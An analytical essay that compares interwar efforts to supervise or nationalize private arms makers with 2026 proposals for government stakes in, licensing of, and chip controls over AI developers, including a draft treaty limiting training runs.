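Shareholders that are also suppliers might seem to have more leverage, because a developer needs what they sell. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea invested in Anthropic in May 2026, and an investment arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought Class N shares in November. All three companies would have good reasons to oppose a halt.

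A supplier's usual threat is to stop supplying, which would make it harder for a developer to train models. It could also hurt American companies in other ways, for example by leaving them short of chips to serve customers or resume training afterwards, but the supplier would lose sales too. Samsung and SK hynix could also bring a claim under the US–South Korea trade agreement, but that agreement is one of those under which tribunals must accept the security exception.

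Suppliers have more power over the developer than over the government. Zinner reports that Anthropic's contracts give some suppliers rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but he adds that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. If suppliers insisted on full payment during a halt, Anthropic might ask the government for help or to end the halt early.

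SoftBank would probably press hardest. At the end of September it valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion, before the last $10 billion payment. If a halt cut the value of the stake, including that payment, by half, SoftBank would lose about $55 billion on paper. It has also taken out a $10 billion loan whose terms depend on the value of OpenAI's shares, so a large fall could force it to provide more collateral or repay early.

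Singh reports in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that SoftBank is also paying for data centers that OpenAI is expected to use. A halt could therefore reduce the value of its OpenAI shares and the demand for its buildings. Changing plans can be costly. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in a single quarter after revising its purchases of power equipment, according to Observer. Yet if SoftBank responded to a halt by delaying the data centers, OpenAI would have less computing power for training.

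A supplier could weaken a halt more directly by offering a place to train AI that the halt does not cover. If the halt applied only to computers in the United States, Humain's planned data centers in Saudi Arabia could become such a place, even if Humain sold all its shares in SpaceX.

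## Supervising or nationalizing private arms makers, 1919–36

In 1919 the founders of the League of Nations agreed that private arms manufacture was "open to grave objections". Article 8 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, required the League's Council to advise on how to prevent the "evil effects" of such manufacture. By the end of 1936, three of the main naval powers had responded differently. A US Senate committee had voted four to three in favor of the government making most of its own weapons, a British Royal Commission had rejected a state monopoly, and France had begun to nationalize its arms makers.

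Arms Control Law's *The Private Manufacture of Arms and its "Evil Effects" under International Law* (2012) argues that Article 8 recorded an objection to private manufacture but did not oblige any country to ban it. Article 8 also required the Council to consider the needs of members that could not make their own weapons, and those needs became one of the main arguments against a ban.

### Six charges against arms firms

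In September 1921 a League of Nations commission of politicians, employers, workers, economists and military officers listed six charges against arms companies. Twelve years later, governments that wanted to abolish private arms manufacture were still quoting most of them, according to the League's *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933).

Campaigners wrongly presented the charges as the League's findings. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons in April 1934 that the 1921 report referred to no evidence, gave arguments on both sides and reached no conclusion (Hansard (1934)). Another minister had said in 1926 that it "merely tabulates the objections" (Hansard (1926)). Simon's government opposed abolition, so he had a reason to play down the charges, but he was quoting the commission's statement that it could not recommend abolition.

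The charges could still have been true. Some of the best evidence came later, from a US Senate committee under Gerald Nye that investigated the arms industry from 1934 to 1936.

- **Firms stirred up war scares and urged their own countries to arm.** The evidence for this is good in at least one case. American shipbuilders were paying the lobbyist William Shearer while he promoted a scare about war with Britain in 1928 and 1929, according to the US Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936).
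- **They tried to bribe officials at home and abroad.** The Nye Committee (1936) concluded that arms makers and their agents had corrupted foreign officials. It had less proof of bribery at home. One shipbuilder's representative claimed that he could get a bill through Congress for $50,000, but that may have been a boast.
- **They spread false reports about other countries' military programs.** In 1932 the president of Bath Iron Works, a shipbuilder in Maine, spread an alarming story about Japan's intentions to help win a naval appropriation. The committee called the story alarmist, which is not quite the same as proving it false.
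- **They influenced the public by controlling newspapers.** A friendly newspaper syndicate carried the Bath story. That shows the company had access to the press, but not that it controlled any newspapers.
- **They formed international rings that played countries off against each other.** Latvia told the League in 1926 that arms firms had encouraged competition between neighboring states to sell more weapons. This was a buyer's own experience, though a rather general account of it.
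- **They formed international trusts that raised prices.** Latvia blamed its high prices on firms acting together. Before the First World War, armor makers from Britain, Germany, France and the United States had also pooled their patents in a company called Harvey United Steel. The pool shows that rivals cooperated across borders, but not how much it added to the price of armor.

Many Americans believed the most famous accusation of the 1930s, that arms makers had drawn their country into the First World War. According to the US Capitol Visitor Center, the committee held 93 hearings with more than 200 witnesses and found ample evidence that arms makers had profited from the war, but little that they had conspired to bring the country into it.

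### Three attempts at supervision

The League first tried to control arms sales by urging governments to ratify an arms-trade convention signed in 1919, but the United States refused in July 1922. Levermore (1922), in *Reduction of Armaments and a Treaty of Guarantee with Regional Agreements*, reports that eleven countries had ratified by that October, most on condition that all the great powers did the same. The League then prepared a new arms-trade convention and postponed its work on private manufacture until governments had negotiated that convention (Hansard, 1925).

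| Proposal | What needed a licence | What governments would publish | International inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-traffic convention, 1925 | Exports, though a government declaration could sometimes replace the licence | Arms trade figures and details of warships built for foreign governments | None | Never took effect |
| Draft on private manufacture, 1929 | Private arms factories | Licences and output, in disputed detail | None | Left to the Disarmament Conference |
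| Draft articles, 1934 | Arms manufacture, exports and imports | Licences, orders, shipments and yearly output | State and private factories | Never adopted |

Governments signed the 1925 convention in Geneva on 17 June, but few ratified it. By December 1929, France and the Netherlands were the only arms-producing countries known in London to have done so (Hansard (1929)). The others had little reason to ratify before their competitors did, since a country that published its arms sales might lose customers to one that did not.

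Countries that imported their weapons also complained, fairly, that the convention would have made their purchases public, while a country with its own factories could arm without publishing anything. To treat both equally, the League had to deal with manufacture as well.

The Council appointed a special commission for this in December 1926 (Hansard (1930)). Its members met in August 1928 but could not agree on a single text (Hansard (1928)). Their 1929 draft would have required private arms makers to hold a government licence but left open how much governments should disclose about their own arsenals. If the rules covered only private companies, a country with large state factories could reveal very little of its arms production, while a country that relied on private companies would reveal most of it.

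The dispute passed to the Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932. Denmark, France, Poland and Spain proposed to abolish private manufacture. Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States opposed the proposal. Turkey wanted international ownership of every arms factory, with each center making only some kinds of weapon so that no country could arm itself from its own industry. In February 1933 the responsible committee voted not to discuss the substance of these proposals and sent them to a higher body, so the committee could not draft anything.

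The United States restarted the work with a memorandum on 15 June 1934, and the committee adopted draft articles on 2 July. The League of Nations' *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934) reproduces both. The articles would have required an arms maker to hold a licence describing what it could make and to report every order to its government immediately. Governments would have sent copies of these licences and lists of orders to a Permanent Disarmament Commission, which would have published them. Governments would also have sent the Commission each import or export licence before the weapons were shipped. The Commission's inspectors could have visited factories regularly, but could not have examined trade secrets or a company's finances.

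The draft resolved the argument about arsenals by applying the same rules to state and private factories. But one article prohibited the manufacture of weapons beyond the amounts set in the disarmament treaty, and governments had not agreed on those amounts. Inspectors would have known what a factory produced, but they would have had no agreed limit to compare it with.

The plan also had weak political support. Germany had left the conference in October 1933, and Italy did not take part in the committee that adopted the draft. Japan's delegate would promise only to forward the results to Tokyo. Britain later resisted allowing international inspectors into its factories. The conference faded out without a treaty, and the plan for supervising arms makers never took effect.

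### Countries without arms factories

A ban on private manufacture could also have made it harder for small countries to buy weapons in wartime. Under a Hague convention of 1907, a neutral government could not supply arms to a country at war, but private companies in neutral countries could. If every arms factory belonged to a state, a country with no factories could buy only from its allies once war began. It might therefore stockpile weapons in peacetime or build its own factories, neither of which would help disarmament.

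The four governments that favored abolition replied that private firms already needed their government's consent to export arms, so importing countries gained little from the private system. They thought the Covenant had changed the old law of neutrality, because its members should no longer treat an aggressor and its victim alike. They also expected the disarmament treaty to limit stockpiles.

Their first point was strong, because a small country that relied on a British arms company already depended on the British government's permission. Their other two points required small countries to rely on collective security and on a treaty that nobody had signed. Britain and the United States, which made this objection on behalf of countries without factories, also had arms exports to protect. That probably helps explain why they pressed the objection, though it doesn't make it wrong.

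### The Nye Committee's case for public ownership

Nye's committee agreed unanimously that the arms industry needed strict regulation. In June 1936 the majority (Nye, Clark, Pope and Bone) also wanted the government to own enough factories to build all its warships, armor, projectiles and gun forgings, and to supply the army's powder, rifles, pistols and machine guns.

Their best argument was that regulation had already failed. The Vinson-Trammell Act's cap on warship profits was equivalent to 11.1 percent of a ship's cost, so a company could keep more money by reporting higher costs. Shipbuilders and their suppliers met at length to agree on how to count overheads. The Treasury would not see the figures for a cruiser until three or four years after work began, and to check them properly it would have to audit the yard's civilian work too.

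The committee had seen how large profits could be without a limit. New York Shipbuilding made 33.4 percent on the cruiser Indianapolis and 36.9 percent on the Chester. Navy officials had told congressional committees that the profit on the Chester was $983,000, but the company told Nye's investigators it was $2,946,706. Preliminary studies suggested that a navy yard could have built a cruiser for about $2.1 million less in 1927. The navy did not examine its builders' costs, so it could not reliably tell whether it was overpaying.

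The majority also thought that the government could not control a company's foreign dealings without effectively managing the company. If so, regulation strict enough to work would come close to public ownership. In wartime, the government would also need the companies too much to bargain with them. A court official had recently accepted Bethlehem's average profit of 22 percent on its First World War shipbuilding contracts, citing the high peacetime profits that Nye's own hearings had revealed.

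The plan was a modest form of nationalization. Government plants already built about half of the navy's ships. The majority estimated that expanding the navy's yards enough for a considerable naval race could cost as little as $23.6 million. In wartime, private factories would still produce weapons, using tools the government had bought in advance. The majority left aircraft out of the plan because their designs were still changing quickly.

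The minority, Senators George, Vandenberg and Barbour, doubted that public ownership would reduce armaments. They expected towns with government factories to press for enough orders to keep the factories busy. They thought higher costs per weapon at a factory running below capacity would be another reason to order more. They also feared that the country would lose private companies that could make weapons in an emergency.

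The minority's argument about towns fits the cases of Pembroke dockyard and Congressman Dallinger's campaign for navy yard work. But private companies applied the same kind of pressure. A vice president of the shipbuilder Newport News said he would rather "kill the Navy bill entirely" than have navy yards receive part of the money. The majority seems more reliable on profits and costs than on disarmament, because its evidence was mostly about what the government paid.

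Congress did not adopt the majority's plan. It relied instead on the supervision of arms makers that it had introduced in August 1935. In a later reply to the League of Nations, the US government enclosed the first annual report of the new National Munitions Control Board.

### The British Royal Commission

The British government appointed its own inquiry in February 1935 under a retired judge, Sir John Bankes. According to the National Archives, the inquiry had to consider a state monopoly on arms manufacture, both for Britain alone and together with other countries. It also had to look for ways to reduce the objections to private manufacture if that continued.

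Witnesses against the companies argued that these firms created war scares to sell arms, especially abroad, and were less reliable suppliers than a state monopoly would be. According to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), Harry Pollitt, speaking for the Communist Party, used League figures to argue that Britain was the world's largest arms exporter. He also named people with interests in arms firms, including Bankes himself. Sir Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, was among the companies' strongest defenders.

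The commission decided against a state monopoly. According to *British Findings*, a United Press Association summary from October 1936, the commission expected a state industry to need a special reserve of labor and to draw arms production into party politics. It did not think private manufacture had led to great abuse, but it wanted stricter supervision in peacetime and full government control of arms production as soon as a war began.

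The best argument for this position was that Britain was rearming, and to create a state monopoly the government would have had to buy the private firms or build replacements just when it needed arms most. According to the Labour MP Philip Noel-Baker, the government was buying about £80 million worth of munitions in one year, mostly from private firms (Hansard). A private engineering company could also return to civilian work when orders fell, whereas the government might have to keep a state factory open.

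That argument is weaker for a country trying to disarm, which has fewer orders to place and more time to reorganize. The commission seems to have recognized this, since it said it could not recommend a general state monopoly as international policy "while present conditions obtain", according to British Official Wireless' *Partial Acceptance*.

The commission rejected state ownership, but the historian David G. Anderson writes in *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry* that it also scolded the government for its lax control of arms sales abroad and recommended sweeping changes. The government accepted the conclusion against a state monopoly in May 1937 but adopted only some of the proposed controls, leaving a system closer to the existing one than to the one the commission wanted. Noel-Baker opened a Commons debate on the government's reply later that month (Hansard (1937)).

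### Nationalization in France

France had argued at Geneva for abolishing private arms manufacture, but its own law was unusually permissive. France told the League in January 1933 that anyone could make guns and empty shells. The state kept a monopoly on gunpowder and most high explosives, and a company making the French army's models had to notify the local prefect and keep a register.

France's first argument for abolishing private arms manufacture was that a private arms company needs growing demand to earn a return on its capital, and international tension creates that demand. France and its allies in the debate also argued that a state monopoly would make secret rearmament harder. A factory that made both tractors and guns could hide military work among its civilian orders, and there would be fewer such factories if the state did all the final military work itself. They wanted to keep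 civilian production private and nationalize only the stage at which a product became fit solely for war.

The Popular Front, a coalition of left-wing parties under Léon Blum, won the election of 1936 and passed a nationalization law on 11 August. The law gave the government until the end of March 1937 to take over arms factories, with compensation. The war ministry took Renault's tank works at Issy-les-Moulineaux, Schneider's gun workshops at Le Creusot and Hotchkiss's machine-gun factory, among others. The air ministry grouped most airframe factories into six regional companies with the state as majority owner. It kept some former owners, including Marcel Bloch and Henry Potez, as managers. The largest makers of aircraft engines stayed private.

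French factories delivered only a few dozen military aircraft a month in 1937 and much of 1938, but several hundred a month by the spring of 1940. Critics blamed nationalization for the low early output. Its defenders pointed out that the government had inherited small, old-fashioned workshops and, until 1938, had ordered too few aircraft to justify new machinery. Both explanations are partly right. The reorganization clearly disrupted work, but the later growth makes it hard to argue that state ownership had ruined the industry.

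France's experience also supports the American majority's caution about aircraft. A government considering public ownership of AI developers would face a technology that changes even faster.

In September 1936, a month after France's nationalization law passed, Blum's government approved a large rearmament program in response to Germany's. Nationalization may have prevented some private profit from that program, which was one of the law's aims. But the cabinet itself chose to buy more weapons, and owning the factories gave it no reason to buy fewer.

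The big private shipyards were largely unaffected. In December 1936 a private yard at Saint-Nazaire laid the keel of the battleship Jean Bart.

### Whether naval limits needed public ownership

None of the three naval treaties depended on the League's work on private arms manufacture. The League treated naval limits and private manufacture as separate subjects. In September 1922 its Assembly asked for one conference on private arms makers and another on extending the Washington limits to more countries. The League's *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923) listed the two subjects under different headings.

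The parties to the Washington Treaty did not need to agree about ownership either. At Geneva in 1933, France wanted to abolish private arms manufacture and the other four wanted to keep it. All five were still bound by the treaty's limits.

Britain and Japan needed to supervise private shipbuilders, and did so through narrow laws. When the League asked in 1932 whether arms makers needed a permit, Britain cited its acts implementing the Washington and London treaties. Japan cited a 1924 law that required official permission to build or repair a naval vessel and also applied in Korea and Taiwan. These permits covered the ships the treaties limited, even though there was no general agreement on rifles, shells or company ownership.

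The United States supervised its arms makers even less. In January 1933, when it had been a party to the Washington Treaty for more than nine years, it told the League that the federal government required no special permit to manufacture arms. American yards built no capital ships above the limit, mainly because the navy ordered none. A government could therefore keep the limit without licensing its shipbuilders, though a large foreign order would have been a much harder test.

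Naval treaties also had two advantages over the Disarmament Conference's plan for factories. Governments had first agreed on the size and number of ships, so officials had definite limits to enforce, and ships were easier to identify than the products of a factory that made both civilian and military goods. The naval record is therefore good evidence that supervision can be enough for a large, recognizable product with an agreed limit, but weaker evidence about weapons that a company could make alongside ordinary goods.

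Private ownership may have mattered more before a treaty was signed than after. Three American shipbuilders had $53.7 million of cruiser contracts at stake when the Geneva naval conference met in 1927. According to the US Senate report, they admitted an interest in the conference's failure. They secretly employed Shearer to work against an agreement. He had gone to court in 1924 to save the battleship Washington, and he later claimed credit for eight cruisers then under construction.

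Shearer had reason to exaggerate, since he sued the companies for more money. The Anglo-American dispute over cruisers could also have ended the conference without him. The episode is still the strongest naval argument for public ownership, because a navy yard would have had no shareholders to pay for a campaign against a treaty.

But Shearer testified that an American admiral, William Pratt, had urged him to go to Geneva, and that the navy had given him secret information. Navy officers like Pratt would still have wanted more cruisers even if the government had owned every shipyard.

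## Forms of state control over AI developers

Léon Blum's government nationalized French arms makers, but President Trump doesn't want to nationalize AI developers. When asked about nationalizing the leading AI laboratories in an interview that TIME (2026) published on 1 October, he gave what TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* calls a categorical no. He was more open to buying part of them. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quotes his answer: "I might. Maybe I could do that."

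A government can control an AI developer by owning all or part of it. It could also license and inspect developers, control the chips they need, or rely on their voluntary commitments.

| Form of control | What it could stop | Law it needs | Public money | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full public ownership | Research, training, release and sales | An act of Congress | Trillions of dollars | Mostly through leaks and foreign spying |
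| Minority stake | Nothing, unless it carries a veto or enough votes | Disputed | None if companies donate the shares | The company keeps training while the government collects dividends |
| Licensing with inspection | Training runs and releases that the law defines | An act of Congress | Inspectors' salaries | Late declarations, refused visits, undeclared runs |
| Control of chips and data centers | Large training runs by anyone | An act of Congress and help from chipmaking countries | Inspectors, and perhaps compensation | Missing chips and unexplained power use |
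| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the companies agree to stop | Perhaps protection from antitrust law | Almost none | A company leaves, or releases a model it should not have |

### Full public ownership

A government that owned the developers could stop a training run as easily as Navy Secretary Denby stopped work on the battleship South Dakota. It could also stop research by giving its researchers other work. Licensing would miss some of this research, because a licence usually applies to something an inspector can count, such as FLOP, and a small experiment that makes training more efficient would fall below any likely limit. A public owner would also have no outside shareholders to compensate and no need to keep up with competitors at home.

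Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes partial state control, in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training through a public-private partnership at sites with extensive security. He thinks this would be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by a large technology company or a single country. He also expects costs to push governments in this direction, because the largest training run of 2030 might use 5 gigawatts of power and require hundreds of billions of dollars.

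Belfield seems to have been right about the cost, but private investors have been willing to pay it. A government that wanted to own the developers would now have to buy them out. Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that a half stake in the largest American AI companies is worth nearly $7 trillion. On that estimate, buying them outright would cost about $14 trillion, or nearly three years of federal revenue. The government would also inherit their financial obligations, including Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of purchase commitments.

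The president could not do this without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

Public ownership would not restrain AI development if the government wanted to build faster, as Blum's government did after it nationalized the arms factories. Other countries might also find it harder to notice that development had sped up. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's computing contracts comes from the prospectus it filed to sell shares, and a secret government project would not file one. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his partnership, so China would probably see the partnership as a rival program in its early years.

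### The equity proposals of 2026

The idea of a small government stake came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who first raised it with the Trump administration in early 2025. By July 2026 he was suggesting that the leading American developers each give 5 percent of their shares to a government fund, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI's 5 percent would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Altman argued that this was the best way to let the public benefit from AI. He was also under political pressure, so he may have hoped that a government with shares would be friendlier.

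It was not clear that other companies would join. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Trump liked the general idea of public stakes in AI companies. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

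Sanders wants ten times as much, and he wants votes. The bill he introduced in June would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, which they would pay in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business, and only that part would owe the tax.
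- A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares.
- The fund could not sell the shares or use its money to bail out AI companies.
- Congress could spend 5 percent of the shares' average market value each year, partly on payments of about $1,000 to each American.

The board would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the bill summary quoted in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Sanders presents public ownership as a way to restrain AI as well as a source of income. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* reports that, on the day he introduced the bill, he said Americans must be able to slow AI down. The bill had almost no chance of passing in the Republican Congress of 2026.

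The government has used only the smallest of these models. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It got no seat on the board, and the agreement requires it to vote with the board on most shareholder questions.

### Income without control

A company can separate the right to profits from the right to vote, as Anthropic does with its share classes. Shareholders' votes help choose the board, which appoints the managers. A government whose shares carry no votes has no part in that process, however much money it receives. The US government's Intel shares do carry votes, but it has promised to cast most of them as the board wishes, so the effect is much the same.

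Even the 50 percent stake Sanders proposes might not let the government stop a training run. Half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not outvote its founders. The plan would get around this by giving the government half the board seats, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*. But because a tied board vote normally fails, the government's directors could block a new project that needed the board's approval but would need at least one other director's vote to halt work already under way.

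A "golden share" would suit restraint better because it can give a government a veto without any claim on profits. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. Its vetoes there are mostly meant to keep production going, for example by stopping the company from closing plants too soon. A golden share in an AI developer could instead require the government's consent before any training run above a set size. Congress could impose the same requirement on every developer, including companies founded later, through a licensing law.

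A stake can also give the government a reason to oppose restraint. If a halt in training cut OpenAI's value by 30 percent, a 5 percent stake worth $42.6 billion would lose about $13 billion. The federal budget could easily absorb that loss, but the political damage might be harder to bear, since Trump has boasted about the profit on the Intel shares. Their value rose as high as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

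The problem would be much larger with Sanders's fund. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Sanders expects this to come from dividends, and because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October. The public would be waiting for these companies to grow enormously, and a president who proposed to slow them down would be proposing smaller checks for every voter. Sanders could fairly reply that the public also bears the risks of AI, which private investors can mostly ignore, but people tend to notice a smaller check sooner than a lower risk of disaster.

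Government stakes in chip companies raise similar concerns. Trump has considered one in Nvidia, and CoinGape's *White House Backs Trump’s Idea of a US Government Stake in Nvidia* (2026) suggests that a government with Nvidia shares might hesitate to tighten export controls. Tighter controls could already cost the government money. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, a January 2026 rule gives it a share of the proceeds when companies sell certain AI chips to China.

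CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, who compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. He also points out that the administration bought its stakes without approval from Congress. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, is a good way to share profits but a poor model for controlling companies, because it limits itself to 10 percent of any listed company.

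### Licensing private plants: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The best argument for licensing is that the government stays outside the business it supervises. It can refuse a license without losing dividends, and when a company breaks the rules, its competitors have a reason to report it. The British shipbuilding law of 1922 worked this way, but it covered a product with few makers and very few buyers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, extended the method to thousands of private factories making ordinary goods.

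Each government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention promises never to make, hold or use chemical weapons. The treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that suits that purpose. A company can therefore legally own a chemical that would be banned in a shell. Article VII requires each government to prohibit people and companies on its territory, and its citizens abroad, from doing anything the treaty forbids the government itself to do. A similar rule would have covered many of the German submarine designers in The Hague.

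The treaty sorts chemicals by danger and usefulness. The most dangerous group has the tightest limits, and a country may hold no more than one ton of those chemicals in total.

| Group | Example | Plants must declare production above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams a year, for permitted research or medical work | Every declared site |
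| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 ton a year for most chemicals | 10 tons a year for most chemicals |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tons a year | 200 tons a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone, a solvent | 200 tons a year in most cases | 200 tons a year |

Companies report to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for the two lower groups. They check whether the plant matches its declaration and whether it is making any Schedule 1 chemicals. In a normal year they visit 241 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. The OPCW costs about €80 million a year, which is less than Anthropic earns in a day.

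A government that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country, declared or not. The other government cannot refuse, though it can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting access to some rooms. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may be reluctant to make an accusation that inspectors could fail to prove, or to invite one in return.

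The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good record with private industry. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments declared 97 former weapons factories, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The owners converted the others to peaceful use. The worst known violations since 1997 came from governments, including Syria's, which used chemical weapons after joining the treaty.

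### American delays and exceptions

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention five days before it took effect. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the main American producers, had supported the treaty, partly because countries outside it would lose access to some foreign markets. The association estimated the possible loss at up to $600 million a year.

Even with the industry's support, the United States was three years late in opening its plants to inspectors. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, the Commerce Department took another fourteen months to write its rules, and inspectors first visited an American industrial site in May 2000. Japanese and European competitors had already been receiving inspectors. Japan had passed its law within weeks of the March 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which a religious group released sarin it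 had made itself.

Congress also weakened the inspections. The 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States. The treaty doesn't give governments the right to do either. Presidents have apparently never refused an inspection on these grounds, but they would be most tempted to do so in the cases a rival most wanted to check. More reasonably, the law requires officials to get a warrant if a company refuses to admit inspectors, and it lets a company that loses trade secrets through an inspection sue the US government.

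The US government was even slower to destroy the chemical weapons it owned. The Chemical Weapons Convention originally set a 2007 deadline for destroying stockpiles, and the United States finished in July 2023. People living near the stockpiles had objected to burning the weapons, and Congress then paid for safer methods. Domestic politics delayed the destruction even though the government owned the weapons.

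A private dispute later tested how far the law reached. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that a friend of hers was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole one toxic chemical from her employer, bought another online, and spread them on the woman's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

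In Bond v. United States (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the law used to convict Bond to cover a local assault that Pennsylvania could punish itself. The other three thought Congress had meant to cover it but had no power to do so. The majority did not reconsider a 1920 precedent that lets Congress carry out treaties with laws it could not otherwise pass.

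The Bond decision would not stop Congress from licensing AI training. A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is clearly interstate business, so Congress could regulate it without relying on a treaty. The decision matters more for how Congress words the law. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft's definition of AI might be broad enough to cover spellcheckers, and a court might narrow a law that broad in ways the other country had not expected.

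### Would the chemical model work for AI?

A limit in FLOP resembles a limit in tons because inspectors could use either to decide which sites deserve attention. Small amounts escape both limits, which matters more for AI because a better training method would make every later run more powerful.

AI developers would also have more reason than chemical companies to delay a law that restricted their main business. Chemical companies earned their money from plastics, medicines and pesticides, so the treaty restricted almost nothing they wanted to sell. Even with their support, Congress took eighteen months to pass the law carrying out the treaty.

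### Control of chips and data centers

Supporters of this approach would supervise the equipment as well as the company. A developer can rename a project or hire a contractor, but large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each of the goods under international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

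The method could stop a training run by any company, including an unknown one. It would need cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips. Existing chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with around 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, but they are unsure about centers with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use to a suspicious foreign government.

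Better training methods would gradually weaken these controls. The same paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what now takes 10²⁴. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers, or else restrict research into better methods.

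### Voluntary agreement

Companies can agree among themselves much faster than Congress can legislate, and they know more about their models than any official does. Biologists set a precedent in 1974, when a group of American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. Scientists agreed on safety rules the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California, and in 1976 the US government made these rules a condition of its research grants.

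Most of those scientists depended on public grants, so the government could use its power as a buyer to back up their agreement. The rules did not bind private companies. AI developers don't depend on public money either, and they are competing for customers. Six developers signed the White House accord in September, but any of the six could leave.

American antitrust law may also hinder a pause agreed among developers. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution, even if their reasons are good. The Defense Production Act offers some protection for voluntary agreements that the government approves for national defense, and a pause might qualify. A government could tell a rival state that its companies had agreed to stop, but it could not promise that they would keep to the agreement.

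### Who owes what in two draft schemes

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have written a full draft treaty. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their draft combines licensing with control of chips:

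- **Large runs.** Governments would neither conduct training above 10²⁴ FLOP nor permit any company in their jurisdiction to do so. For further training of existing models the limit would be 10²³.
- **Medium runs.** A run above 10²² FLOP would need advance notice, including all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve it in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list.
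- **Chips.** Within 120 days, governments would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site.
- **Research.** Governments would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or helps people evade monitoring.

The chip limit follows from the limits on training. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with unmonitored chips could easily cross the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the upper one. The 10²⁴ limit is very strict, since it is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and many existing models exceed it.

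The draft treaty would leave large data centers in private hands. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, and the paper suggests that the US government could use its power to take property with compensation. The treaty would bind governments, and each would have to pass its own law to bind its companies. The paper cites the American chemical weapons law of 1998 as a precedent. That law shows that Congress can pass such legislation, but it came eighteen months after the chemical weapons treaty took effect, and the draft allows 120 days.

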